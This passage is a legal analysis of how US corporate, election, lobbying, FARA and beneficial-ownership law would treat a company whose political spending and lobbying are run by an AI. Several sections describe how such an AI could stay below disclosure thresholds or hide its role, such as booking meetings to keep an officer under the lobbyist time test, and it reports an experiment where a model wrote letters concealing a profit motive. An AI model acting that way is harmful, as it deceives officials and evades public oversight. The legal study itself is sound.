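Directors of a Delaware corporation may delegate much of their work, but they remain responsible for directing the business. State law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees and carefully chosen outside experts. Software does not fit easily on that list, because the statute refers to an expert as a "person". Directors can still use an AI's analysis, but their protection is clearer if a competent human has checked it and presents it to them.

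Courts usually defer to business decisions, including bad ones. But in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), Delaware's Supreme Court said this deference does not protect directors who have abdicated their functions. A year later, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, it found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, with no written analysis of the price. A director who approved a $200,000 political payment without opening the AI's memo would have done even less to inform herself, though the sum would be far smaller.

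A manager does not breach her duty merely by agreeing with the AI. If she reads four hundred recommendations, questions the doubtful ones and approves them all, she has used her judgment each time. If she approves them unread, she has probably failed in her duty of care. A corporation can protect directors, and to a lesser extent officers, from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. The same court said in *In re Walt Disney* (2006) that bad faith includes deliberately ignoring a known duty. A nominee who agreed from the start never to think about her decisions would come close to that.

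LLCs allow much more freedom. Delaware lets an operating agreement remove a manager's fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, but not the basic contractual duty of good faith and fair dealing. A founder who requires the manager to follow the software could therefore give up the right to sue her for doing so. She would then probably not be in breach if she approved the software's decisions without reading them. The agreement would not protect her from the FEC or a prosecutor if a payment was illegal.

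An owner who is happy with the AI's choices may tolerate a breach, but if she sells the company or it goes bankrupt, new managers or a trustee may want the money back. PacMar has sued Kao, his wife and other former executives over at least 39 allegedly illegal political contributions made with about $173,968 of company funds, according to Hawaii Free Press' *Hawaii defense contractor exec must face some campaign finance conspiracy claims*. The sum includes the $150,000 that went through the shell company.

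## Do the foreign-money rules reach an AI?

The rules probably do not apply to an AI acting on its own. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money on American elections, and an FEC rule bars them from taking part in a company's decisions about such spending. That rule is the closest thing in current election law to a test of who makes a decision rather than whose money pays for it. But software is not a foreign national, wherever it was built. The rules affect an AI-controlled company mainly when a foreign person or company uses the AI to direct the company.

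### The ban and the rule on decisions

Section 30121 of title 52 of the U.S. Code bars foreign nationals from making contributions, directly or indirectly, in connection with a federal, state or local election. They also may not give to party committees or pay for independent expenditures, and nobody may solicit or accept a contribution from them.

The term "foreign national" covers foreign governments and political parties, companies organized or mainly based abroad, and individuals who are not U.S. citizens, U.S. nationals, or lawful permanent residents. Congress borrowed part of this definition from the Foreign Agents Registration Act. An American subsidiary of a foreign company is usually not a foreign national itself, because it is organized and based in the United States.

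The statute does not mention how a company reaches its decisions, but under the FEC's rule, 11 CFR 110.20(i), a foreign national may not "direct, dictate, control, or directly or indirectly participate in" a company's decisions about election spending. Another part of the rule forbids anyone to knowingly give substantial assistance with a prohibited payment, so a human front could break it even if she is an American citizen.

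A court would probably reject the argument that an AI is an "individual" who is not a citizen, and therefore a foreign national. The reason is the same one that makes an AI unlikely to count as an "individual" under the straw-donation ban. If the argument succeeded, every AI would be a foreign national, including one built in Ohio for an American owner, and none could ever become a citizen.

The rule on decisions may be open to challenge. A company could cite *FEC v. Swallow*, the ruling against the FEC's old clause on helping with straw donations, and argue that section 30121 forbids foreigners to make contributions but not to discuss an American company's contributions. The FEC could answer that the statute covers contributions made "indirectly", and that a foreigner who gets a company to give has made an indirect contribution.

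### How little participation it takes

The FEC applied the rule to American Pacific International Capital (APIC), a California investment company that gave $1.3 million in 2015 to Right to Rise USA, a super PAC supporting Jeb Bush for president. APIC belonged to a foreign corporation. Two Chinese nationals, Gordon Tang and Huaidan Chen, owned most of that corporation and sat on APIC's board. The FEC's *Conciliation Agreement* (2019) sets out what happened:

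1. In January 2015, Neil Bush, the candidate's brother and an APIC board member, asked Wilson Chen whether the company would contribute. Wilson Chen was APIC's executive director and a U.S. citizen.
2. In February, Neil Bush discussed the idea with Tang in Singapore. He then emailed Wilson Chen and Huaidan Chen that Tang was interested in donating legally through APIC.
3. At Tang's direction, Huaidan Chen replied that Tang wanted Wilson Chen to follow up and check with the company's lawyer.
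4. APIC gave $1 million in March and $300,000 in June.

APIC argued that Wilson Chen was the sole decision-maker and that the money came from its American business. Its chief financial officer cited the profitable sale of a tower in Portland, Oregon, and the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* found nothing to contradict her account of the money. The FEC still concluded that Tang's communications made the contributions illegal and that Wilson Chen had substantially assisted with them. APIC and the three individuals agreed to pay $550,000, and Right to Rise agreed to pay $390,000. The FEC did not find that APIC or the individuals had broken the law knowingly and willfully.

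Wilson Chen's position resembles that of a human front, although he may have exercised more judgment than a front would. The super PAC's lawyer did not ask Chen whether he was a U.S. citizen until after the first contribution arrived, and asked nothing more once he said yes. A U.S. citizen acting as a front for an AI could truthfully give the same answer.

In a later case, Wheatland Tube, an American company, gave $1.75 million to a super PAC that supported Donald Trump. Barry Zekelman, the Canadian who ran its parent company, had taken part in the decision. According to Political Law Briefing, none of the money appeared to have come from abroad, but the FEC rejected the defense that a U.S. citizen had the final say. The two companies paid $975,000, which the Campaign Legal Center called the largest fine ever for breaking the foreign-money ban. The FEC's *MUR #7613* records that the agency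 took no further action against Zekelman himself.

These fines do not show that the FEC enforces the rule consistently. The commissioners initially split 2–2 on a proposed settlement with APIC, according to the FEC's *Certification for MUR 7122*. Ellen Weintraub, the FEC's chair when the case ended, called the agency's investigation "all-too-rare" in her *Statement of Reasons of Chair Ellen L. Weintraub*.

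### Applying the rule to the freight broker

Suppose an American owns the freight broker, an American developer built its AI, and the AI sends $200,000 to a super PAC. The rule bars foreign nationals from taking part in the decision to give, but it does not require a citizen to make that decision. No foreign national took part here, so the rule does not apply.

**A model built abroad.** If the broker buys its AI from a foreign company, the developer is a foreign national even though the software is not. Supplying a product does not normally count as taking part in the customer's decisions. According to a draft FEC advisory opinion, foreign companies may sell goods and services to political committees at the usual price if they stay out of the committees' decisions. By the same reasoning, a developer that sells the broker the same model it sells everyone else has probably not broken the rule.

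The answer could change if the developer trained the model to favor candidates who support lower tariffs on goods from the developer's country. On a plain reading, this would be indirect participation in the spending decisions of the companies that use the model. Deliberate training would be hard to prove, because a model can acquire a political preference from its training data without anyone intending it. Proof would be easier if the developer ran the model as an online service and changed its instructions just before an election, since the developer's records might show the change.

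**A foreign-owned subsidiary.** Now suppose a Canadian company owns the broker. The FEC's lawyers wrote in the APIC case that an American subsidiary may contribute, where corporate contributions are otherwise legal, if the money comes solely from its domestic operations and no foreign national is involved in the decision. The National Law Review (2025) describes the second condition as requiring that U.S. citizens make all election-related decisions. This difference rarely matters when humans decide, but an AI is neither a citizen nor a foreign national, so a subsidiary that let an AI decide could meet the lawyers' version of the condition and fail the other. The text of the rule supports the lawyers' version.

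The subsidiary would still have to show that its parent had not chosen the decision-maker. According to the FEC's lawyers, foreign directors must not determine who will have authority over political spending. If the Canadian parent installed the AI and gave it that authority, the FEC could treat that alone as participation. The arrangement would be safer if the subsidiary's American directors chose the AI, wrote its political instructions and could replace it without asking the parent.

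Even general instructions from the parent could create legal problems. Tang had told Wilson Chen that APIC's political contributions must be legal and affordable, and the FEC's lawyers cited this as evidence that Tang helped set Chen's limits. A Canadian parent that gave the AI a political budget would be doing something similar. An instruction simply to raise profits is a harder case, because it does not mention elections, but the AI might conclude that supporting a senator was the best way to follow it.

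**Instructions from a foreign person.** If a Canadian tells the broker's AI to support the senator and the AI arranges the payment, the Canadian has directed the company's decision, even if the money was American and the AI picked the amount and date. An officer who signed the payment knowing who ordered it would probably be giving substantial assistance.

The law is less clear about an officer who does not know. Under FEC rules, a person acts "knowingly" if she knew of facts that would lead a reasonable person to ask whether the money came from a foreign national, but failed to make a reasonable inquiry. Warning signs include a foreign address or a transfer from a foreign bank. This definition is hard to apply when the money is American and only the instructions are foreign.

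A manager who takes orders about political spending by email from someone she has never met may be working for an AI, an American owner or a foreigner. The foreign-money rules forbid only the foreigner from giving such orders, and the emails could look the same in all three cases. The FEC could trace Tang's role because he spoke and wrote to other people. A foreigner who gave his instructions directly to software might leave no human witnesses, and the only record might be on a server abroad.

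### Why foreigners may be excluded

The leading case is *Bluman v. FEC*. Benjamin Bluman was a Canadian lawyer working in New York, and Asenath Steiman was a doctor with Canadian and Israeli citizenship. Both lived in the United States on temporary visas. They wanted to contribute to candidates, and Bluman also wanted to print flyers supporting President Obama and hand them out in Central Park. They argued that the federal law prohibiting this violated their freedom of speech.

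Writing for a three-judge court in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011), Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, rejected their argument. He explained that the Supreme Court had already allowed governments to bar foreign citizens from voting, serving on juries, and working as police officers, probation officers or public school teachers, because those activities are part of democratic self-government, which a political community may reserve for its members. He reasoned that paying to influence an election is at least as close to self-government as teaching in a public school. The government therefore had a compelling interest in keeping foreigners out of elections, and the ban would survive even strict scrutiny.

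The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in January 2012 without a full opinion, according to the FEC. Lower courts must follow the result, but the affirmance does not commit the justices to all of Kavanaugh's reasoning.

He also read the ban to cover contributions and messages that urge a vote for or against a candidate, but not advertisements about issues. The Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* reports that lawyers for Concord, a Russian company charged over online interference in American politics, later cited this passage in its defense. A foreign person could similarly argue that he may use an American company's AI to promote a trucking bill, as long as the advertisements do not amount to an appeal to vote for its sponsor.

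### Does an AI belong to the political community?

*Bluman* does not extend the existing ban to AI, but it could help Congress defend a new one. An AI cannot vote, hold office or serve on a jury. Kavanaugh thought Congress could treat lawful permanent residents more favorably than temporary visitors because they have a long-term stake in American society and may serve in its armed forces. An AI has no comparable stake and cannot be drafted. If the government may stop a foreign lawyer living in New York from handing out flyers he paid for, it seems that it should also be able to stop software from spending millions.

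Parts of the opinion also weigh against this argument. Bluman and Steiman had pointed out that children and American corporations cannot vote but may still spend money on elections. Kavanaugh replied that the government's interest was in excluding "non-Americans", not non-voters. An AI's inability to vote is therefore not enough to support the argument. He also described American corporations as members of the American political community. In the freight broker's case, the corporation is spending the money, and it would claim that membership whatever software it used.

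His reasons for distrusting foreigners fit an AI poorly too. He wrote that temporary residents owe their primary loyalty to other countries, whose interests may compete with those of the United States. An AI built and owned by Americans has no such tie to another country. Courts also give Congress unusual freedom on immigration and citizenship, but that freedom would not obviously extend to a law about software.

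The zero-member LLC is a better target for such a ban. It is not on Scalia's list of protected speakers, and it is not one of the "entities made up of such citizens", the phrase Kavanaugh used to explain why corporations differ from foreigners.

Some scholars doubt that *Bluman*'s reasoning is sound even for foreigners. The *Cardozo Law Review* article *Contextualizing Corruption* argues that *Bluman* rests on cases from a more xenophobic period and conflicts with *Citizens United*'s rule against favoring some speakers over others. The Supreme Court has also repeatedly refused to let the government limit political spending on the ground that it influences voters. Kavanaugh's focus on corruption in *NRSC v. FEC* makes his reasoning in *Bluman* harder to extend.

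The article instead defends the ban on the ground that politicians may reward foreign spenders through foreign policy, where secrecy and judicial deference make corrupt bargains unusually hard to detect. If the Supreme Court adopted this justification, *Bluman* would offer little support for a ban on AI-controlled companies, because a senator who wanted to reward the freight broker would do it through domestic legislation, as she might for any other American company.

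### Laws on foreign-influenced companies

Some states and cities have gone beyond the federal ban by restricting American companies with foreign shareholders. Seattle's 2020 ordinance covers companies in which one foreign investor owns at least 1 percent or several together own at least 5 percent. No court appears to have ruled on it.

Minnesota used the same thresholds in a 2023 law that covered spending on candidates and ballot measures, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Defending Foreign Corporate Election Spending Ban in Minnesota*. Akin Gump's *New Minnesota Law Aims to Curb Foreign Influence in State Elections* points out that a company with 99 percent American ownership could lose its right to spend. The law also applied to companies in which a foreign investor took part in decisions about political spending. Any other company that spent money had to file a certificate that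 its chief executive signed under penalty of perjury, according to the law firm Wiley's *New Minnesota Law Targets Citizens United*.

A federal judge blocked Minnesota's restrictions in December 2023, shortly before they were due to take effect. The Minnesota Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had brought the case, argued in a later brief that the state had not shown that the law was narrowly tailored. In February 2025, the judge rejected the Chamber's separate argument that federal law overrode the restrictions, but ruled in its favor on free speech.

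Maine's law, which voters approved in 2023, barred companies from spending on candidates and referendums if a foreign government owned at least 5 percent of the company or took part in its decisions about political spending. Two electricity companies and others sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in 2024. An appeals court upheld that order in 2025, finding that the 5 percent threshold was probably too broad to be constitutional.

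Ownership thresholds would not affect an AI-controlled company with American owners, because an AI owns no shares. A human front could truthfully certify that the freight broker had no foreign investors. The rulings do suggest what a state would have to prove if it restricted AI control directly. A foreign investor with 1 percent of a company may have no influence over its politics, so these laws restricted political spending by many companies to prevent foreign influence in a few. A law limited to companies whose AI chooses the political payments would fit its target more closely, but the state would still have to persuade a court that it has a compelling interest in keeping software out of that choice.

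### The gap for ballot measures

The federal ban generally does not cover referendums. The FEC's rule against foreigners taking part in spending decisions refers to elections for federal, state or local "office", so on a plain reading a foreigner may help an American company decide to spend money on a ballot measure. In 2015, the FEC's commissioners could not agree whether to pursue a foreign national accused of spending $327,000 against a California measure, according to *Contextualizing Corruption*. They later dismissed a complaint about an Australian mining company's subsidiary, which had given money to a committee opposing a Montana referendum.

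States have been closing this gap. Kansas and Missouri were among those that passed bans on foreign money in ballot campaigns in 2025, and 25 states had full or partial bans by October 2026, according to a Blaze Media opinion column, *Foreign money is pouring into ballot battles. Half the states aren't ready* (2026). Its main example is the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a non-profit that received $243 million from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and spent more than $130 million on ballot issues. The column notes that this does not prove his money paid for any particular campaign. To reach such mixed funds, the Kansas law also covers donors that took large sums from foreign nationals in the previous four years.

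A foreign person could tell the freight broker's AI to spend the company's money on a road-toll referendum without breaking the federal foreign-money rules. If the state has its own ban, the spending may still be illegal, depending on whether the ban covers foreign instructions or only foreign money. Neither kind of ban would apply if the AI chose to oppose the tolls without any foreign involvement.

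## Would an AI's lobbying have to be registered?

An AI's lobbying would probably not have to be registered unless a human also spent a good deal of time on it. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, the main federal law on the subject, requires companies and lobbying firms to register and report their work only if they have at least one lobbyist, who must be an individual. If the freight broker's AI does most of the work and a human officer attends the meetings, the company may be able to lobby Congress lawfully without appearing in the public register. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) applies regardless of how much time anyone spends, but only to those who act for a foreign government, political party, company or individual.

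### Who counts as a lobbyist

Whether the broker must register depends mainly on four terms that the U.S. Code defines:

- A client is a person or entity that pays someone else to lobby for it. A company whose own employees lobby for it counts as its own client.
- A lobbying contact can be an email as well as a conversation, and it can concern a federal contract or permit as well as a bill, rule or nomination.
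- Lobbying activities are lobbying contacts plus the work that supports them, such as planning and research. Research counts if the person doing it intends it for use in contacts.
- A lobbyist is an individual whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20 percent of her time for that client on lobbying activities over three months.

An AI almost certainly cannot be a lobbyist. The statute requires a lobbyist to be an "individual". It lists that word alongside corporations, firms and other bodies, so the word most naturally means a human being, as the Supreme Court read it in *Mohamad*. The definition also requires payment, and software does not work for pay.

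Even a company with a lobbyist on staff need not register if it spends, and expects to spend, no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, according to the Clerk of the U.S. House's *Notices and Announcements*. A lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less. These limits will next change in January 2029. A company or firm that exceeds them must register within 45 days after its lobbyist makes a second contact or takes a job that will involve more than one, whichever comes first.

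### One officer's quarter

Suppose one of the broker's officers works 480 hours in a quarter, so the 20 percent threshold is 96 hours. The AI reads the trucking bill, works out which members of Congress might support an amendment, and drafts the letters and briefing notes. The officer spends 60 hours preparing for and attending meetings, which is 12.5 percent of her time, so she is not a lobbyist even though she has made many lobbying contacts. If nobody else at the company is a lobbyist either, the company does not have to register, however much it spends.

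If she had done the AI's share of the work herself and it had taken 100 hours, her total would be 160 hours, or a third of her time. She would then be a lobbyist, and the company would have to register if its lobbying expenses exceeded $16,000.

Companies could already divide the work this way among humans. The U.S. House Clerk's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) describes a law firm where one lawyer makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. A second lawyer spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client.

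AI makes the same division much cheaper and lets one person cover far more officials. If each meeting lasts half an hour and the AI does all the preparation, the officer could attend 190 meetings in a quarter and still be an hour below the threshold. An AI managing her calendar could stop booking meetings then, and on a plain reading of the law the company would have done nothing wrong.

Cheap software also makes it easier to stay under the spending threshold. The guidance counts payments to vendors as lobbying expenses, so the cost of running the AI for lobbying presumably counts too. If the officer spent 100 hours on lobbying at $80 an hour and the software cost $2,000, she would be a lobbyist, but the company would be exempt because it spent $10,000, which is below the $16,000 threshold. A team of human researchers could easily have pushed spending over that limit.

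### An early test of AI lobbying

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, tested whether software could do part of a lobbyist's preparation. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model received the title, summary and subjects of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its own business. The model had to decide whether the bill might affect the company, explain its answer and rate its confidence.

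It was right in 75.1 percent of 485 such decisions, slightly better than the 70.9 percent it would have scored by always answering "no". The previous model, text-davinci-002, scored 52.2 percent. When the newer model rated its confidence above 90 out of 100, it was right 79 percent of the time.

The model also wrote letters to the sponsors of bills it classified as relevant. Its first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, supported a bill on negotiating Medicare drug prices and asked for only vague changes. Nay then told the model to seek amendments that would raise the company's profits, and to justify them on broader grounds without disclosing that aim. The second letter proposed that negotiators take the cost of research and development into account. The experiment measured whether the model could identify relevant bills, not whether its letters would persuade anyone. The model is also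 long out of date.

Nay had the model sign as the company's general counsel, which is close to how a human front would work. If a general counsel sent a letter drafted by the model, it would count as her lobbying contact, but she would have spent almost no time drafting it.

Nay warned that companies have an incentive to use less and less human oversight of such letters, and he asked how disclosure law should change in response. He also thought cheaper lobbying could help non-profits and ordinary citizens compete with rich organizations. A rule that required registration for every AI-drafted letter would burden those groups too. Nay, who now supports Delaware's AIC proposal, argued in the same essay that society should not let AI make law.

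### Hiring a lobbying firm

The result changes if the broker pays an outside lobbying firm $10,000 for the quarter and one of the firm's employees spends 40 hours on the broker's account, 30 of them meeting congressional staff and preparing for the meetings. Lobbying takes up 75 percent of her time for this client, and under the Act, that share counts, not lobbying's share of all her work. Because she is a lobbyist and the fee is above $3,500, the firm must register and name the broker as its client. The broker still does not have to register, because it has no lobbyist on its own staff.

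Hiring a firm therefore puts the broker's name on the public record, whether an officer or the AI chose and instructed the firm.

This rule might not cover a business that sold lobbying done entirely by software. The Act defines a lobbying firm as one with at least one employee who is a lobbyist, and an employee must be an individual. On a plain reading, no matter how much a business charged, it would not be a lobbying firm if its human staff never contacted officials.

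### When the AI contacts officials itself

Now suppose the broker's AI emails 300 congressional staff about the trucking bill with no human involved. The definition of a lobbying contact does not require a human sender, but it does require a client, meaning someone who employs or retains another person to lobby. If only software lobbies for the broker, the broker may not be a client, and the emails may not be lobbying contacts. Even if they are, the company has no lobbyist, so it does not have to register, however many emails the AI sends.

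If the emails carried the officer's name with her permission, they would probably count as her contacts, just as a letter is attributed to the executive who signs it even if an assistant wrote it. But they would add almost nothing to the hours she spends lobbying, so she would remain below the time threshold.

A prosecutor could object that this defeats the purpose of the Act. Congress wrote in the statute that the public needs to know about efforts to influence officials, and that earlier lobbying laws had failed partly because their wording was unclear. But the same passage refers to "paid lobbyists". A court would also hesitate to stretch the word "individual", because a knowing violation can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a knowing and corrupt one up to five years in prison.

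The officials might not learn that they were dealing with an AI. According to the Clerk of the U.S. House, anyone who speaks to a covered official must, if asked, say whether she has registered and name her client. The disclosures required in written messages concern foreign clients and other foreign interests. The officer could truthfully tell a senator's aide that she represents the freight broker, without mentioning that software decided what she should ask for.

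### What a registration would reveal

Once a company or firm registers, its lobbying filings are public. The registration lists the registrant, the client and the individual lobbyists, along with certain government jobs the lobbyists held in the previous 20 years and some past criminal convictions. Each quarterly report gives the issues and bill numbers, the houses of Congress and agencies contacted, and an estimate of the money involved, with amounts of $5,000 or more rounded to the nearest $10,000.

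Registrants do not have to disclose in their reports who decided what to lobby for. If the broker had to register, the cost of its AI would appear only as part of its total expenses. Its reports would also omit the names of staff who did some lobbying but not enough to meet the definition of a lobbyist.

The Act's rule on affiliated organizations is the closest it comes to requiring disclosure of who is in control. Under the U.S. Code, a registration must name any organization, other than the client, that pays more than $5,000 toward the lobbying in a quarter and actively takes part in planning, supervising or controlling it. The rule would not cover an AI system that did the planning, because an AI system is not an organization.

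However, an AIC in Delaware's proposed trial would be an organization. A parent company that had to register would have to name its AIC in the registration if the AIC both planned the parent's lobbying and paid more than $5,000 toward it. As with political gifts, the AIC might avoid being named by first paying its profits to the parent.

Registered companies and their lobbyists must also report certain political gifts twice a year, including gifts totaling $200 or more to a federal candidate or party committee. The guidance does not list super PACs among the recipients of these gifts, so the broker's $200,000 gift would probably appear only in the FEC's records. Someone comparing those records with the lobbying reports could still connect the company's lobbying with its gift.

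### Work outside the Act

Several kinds of political work that AI can do cheaply fall largely outside the Act. The most important is grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact officials. In the guidance's example, a registered company that wants a road bypass pays for advertisements asking citizens to contact their representatives. The company must report the cost of producing its lobbying plan, which it also uses for direct lobbying, but not the fees for placing the advertisements.

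The freight broker's AI could write to thousands of truck drivers, giving each one a different draft letter to their senators and the addresses to send it to. Drivers who sent the letters would be speaking for themselves, so the company would probably have made no lobbying contacts.

Written comments on proposed rules are not lobbying contacts when they form part of a public proceeding. Testimony to a congressional committee and written answers to an official's request for specific information are also exempt. Congress may have seen less need for reports on comments and testimony because they are usually public already. A comment from the broker would show the company's name, but not that an AI had written the comment and chosen its position.

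Time spent on exempt work can still count toward the 20 percent. If the officer testifies to a committee to support later private meetings with its members, her testimony is a lobbying activity under the guidance, and her time on it would count toward the 96 hours.

Some states define lobbying more broadly. In Maryland, spending $2,000 on grassroots campaigns or earning $2,500 for in-person legislative advocacy can trigger registration, according to the guidebook publisher State and Federal Communications (2026). A spending threshold works better for an AI-controlled company than one based on a human's hours, because a campaign still costs money when software runs it. If the broker's AI spent $3,000 urging Maryland residents to write to their legislators about road tolls, the company might have to register even if none of its officers had met a legislator.

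### Lobbying for a foreign principal

FARA requires people and organizations to register with the Department of Justice if they try to influence American policy or public opinion as agents of a foreign principal. Mondaq's *FARA’s Future* explains that a foreign principal can be a government, a political party, a company or an individual, and that an agent is anyone who acts at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. The law requires the agent to disclose the work but does not forbid it.

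If an American owns the freight broker and its AI decides for itself what to lobby for, there is no foreign principal, so FARA does not apply. As with the foreign-money ban, using a model built abroad would not normally change this.

It would be different if a Canadian trucking company asked the broker's AI to oppose the bill and the AI sent the officer to meet senators, because the broker would then be acting at a foreign company's request. FARA's definition of an agent includes organizations and sets no minimum number of hours, so it would not matter that the officer spent only 60 hours on the work or that software did the rest. FARA is therefore better suited than the Lobbying Disclosure Act to an AI-controlled company, if someone can prove the foreign request.

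The broker might still be exempt from FARA. An agent of a foreign company does not have to register if it engages in lobbying activities and registers under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead. The Clerk of the U.S. House says that agents below the Act's thresholds may register voluntarily, so the broker could do so to get the exemption even though its officer was not a lobbyist. Agents of foreign governments and political parties cannot use this exemption. FARA registrations fell sharply after Congress created it in 1995, according to Mondaq's *A History Of FARA Registration*.

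Businesses also rely on an exemption for commercial activity, but its scope is changing. Venable's *From Low Priority to High Stakes* (2025) reported that the Justice Department had quietly issued advisory opinions that interpreted the exemption more narrowly. According to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), the department said in August 2026 that it was considering a final rule that would expand the exemptions corporations commonly use, but it gave no publication date. *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime* (Bowman and Ginsburg, 2026) still described changes as likely on November 23.

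### How the government has enforced FARA

In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct similar to "more traditional espionage" by foreign governments, and to focus on civil enforcement. She also disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence, according to Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement In 2025*. Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement Update* reports that prosecutors then dropped FARA-related charges against Representative Henry Cuellar because of the new policy. Under that policy, a freight broker that secretly lobbied for a Canadian trucking company would probably not face criminal charges, but could still face a civil case.

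There have since been signs of stricter enforcement. On September 16, 2026, under a new attorney general, the Justice Department publicly warned of the penalties for failing to register. Several states are also passing disclosure laws similar to FARA, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New Year And A Renewed Focus On Foreign Influence Laws* (2026), so a company could face a state case even if federal prosecutors did not pursue one.

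Prosecutors also continued some older cases. In May 2026, a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former member of Congress, and his associate Esther Nuhfer of secretly lobbying for Venezuela's government and state oil company in connection with a $50 million contract. Nuhfer received five years in prison. Marco Rubio, whom they had lobbied when he was a senator, testified at the trial. A senator who had met the freight broker's officer could testify about what the officer said, but would probably know nothing about any foreign instructions to the AI.

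## Would ownership registers or bank checks name an AI?

Neither would name an AI. American ownership rules define a beneficial owner as a human being, so an AI-controlled company could truthfully report only its human owners and officers. Since March 2025, American companies have not had to report even those people to the federal government. Banks still collect some of these names when a company opens an account, but the public cannot see the banks' records.

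### Who counted as a beneficial owner

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. The Act required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Under the U.S. Code's *Beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*, a beneficial owner is an individual who exercises "substantial control" over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it.

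An AI cannot own 25 percent of anything, but it might seem to have substantial control. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists four ways for a person to have it:

- She is a senior officer, such as the chief executive or general counsel.
- She can appoint or remove certain officers or a majority of the directors.
- She is an important decision-maker, meaning that she directs, determines or has substantial influence over decisions about the company's business, finances or structure.
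- She has some other form of substantial control.

The freight broker's AI would not have counted as a beneficial owner, although it fits the description of an important decision-maker almost perfectly. The Act covers only an "individual", which FinCEN takes to mean a natural person. FinCEN likewise says that an outside firm running a company's daily operations cannot be a beneficial owner, but that the company must report any individual who exercises substantial control through the firm. By the same reasoning, the broker might have had to report a founder who controlled the company by writing the AI's instructions.

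The report also required details that software does not have. The company had to give each beneficial owner's full legal name, date of birth and street address, and a number from a passport, driver's license or similar document. A FinCEN identifier could replace the document number, but an individual had to supply the same personal details to get one.

### What an honest report would have said

Suppose the freight broker is an LLC formed in 2024, with one American owner and a separate human manager. It is too small to qualify for the Act's exemption for large operating companies, which requires more than 20 full-time American employees, more than $5 million in annual American sales and an office in the country.

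**The AI advises.** The broker reports its owner and its manager. The report correctly identifies the people in control.

**The AI decides and a human front signs.** The broker reports the same two people. The manager counts because of her office, whether or not she uses her own judgment. The Act excludes an individual who acts as a nominee or agent only if she acts "on behalf of another individual". If a human investor were secretly giving the manager orders, the company would have to report him. Software is not an individual, so a manager who takes orders from an AI stays on the report.

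A manager who wrongly believed that a hidden investor was emailing her would have thought the report needed his date of birth and passport number, and the AI could not have supplied genuine ones. The form could therefore have exposed an AI pretending to be human, but not one whose role the owner and manager already knew about.

**The AI is the formal manager.** If Delaware's proposed AIC had existed then, it would have had to report the humans who owned or controlled its parent company. Its public certificate would have stated that an AI managed it, but the ownership report had no line for the AI's role.

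Bayern's zero-member LLC would have had no owner to report, and perhaps no officer either. FinCEN wrote that it expects individuals to control every reporting company, so each should be able to report at least one beneficial owner. That expectation is wrong for a company controlled only by software. The company would still have had to name its "applicant", the individual who filed its formation papers, and an investigator could have started with that individual, even if they had since withdrawn from the company.

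Voters and journalists could not have looked up the ownership reports. FinCEN kept them in a database for law enforcement, certain other agencies and banks, and they were exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The FEC might have qualified for access, since it enforces federal law. The Act also exempted political organizations and tax-exempt non-profits, so super PACs and most dark money groups did not have to report who controlled them.

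The database could still have helped an investigator connect companies. If an AI ran twenty LLCs for one owner and each gave to the same super PAC, all twenty ownership reports would have listed that owner.

### How the reporting duty ended

The Act became law on January 1, 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the defense bill that contained it. FinCEN's original rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), took effect on January 1, 2024. Late that year, federal courts suspended the duty to report, and they did not fully restore it until February 18, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

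Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would not penalize American citizens or companies for failing to report. An interim rule in March 2025 exempted every company formed in the United States, and a final rule made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026. The new rule covers about 20,000 companies, down from about 32 million under the original, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

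FinCEN also plans to delete the data it has already collected on American companies and individuals. It will identify Americans by their documents, such as a U.S. passport, and delete their data all at once. The deletion will not cover information submitted after February 10, 2027. American companies had filed about 15 million reports, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*.

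### The Treasury's reasons and the critics' answer

The Act allows the Treasury to exempt a class of companies if collecting their information would neither serve the public interest nor be "highly useful" against serious crime. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree. The Treasury concluded that American companies as a class met this test. It argued that law-abiding small businesses spent time and money on reporting, and that ownership data collected indiscriminately would not be very valuable to law enforcement. It also cited privacy, and said that investigators could find out who owns American companies in other ways, according to an analysis by the law firm Crowell on Mondaq.

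The Treasury estimated that the rollback would save billions of dollars a year, nearly all of it from the interim rule. GAO's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, records that FinCEN expected the final rule to save only about $233,000 more in its first year.

Critics answer that the records are valuable because they exist before anyone needs them. Two county prosecutors, Mary Moriarty of Minnesota and Laura Conover of Arizona, argued in a lawsuit filed in Washington, D.C., in November 2026 that without the records, investigators must subpoena one bank after another to find out who is behind a shell company. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, said the final rule "undermines the clear intent of the law", CBS News reported. In May, the audit office had urged the Treasury in a report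 to address the gaps the exemptions created, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

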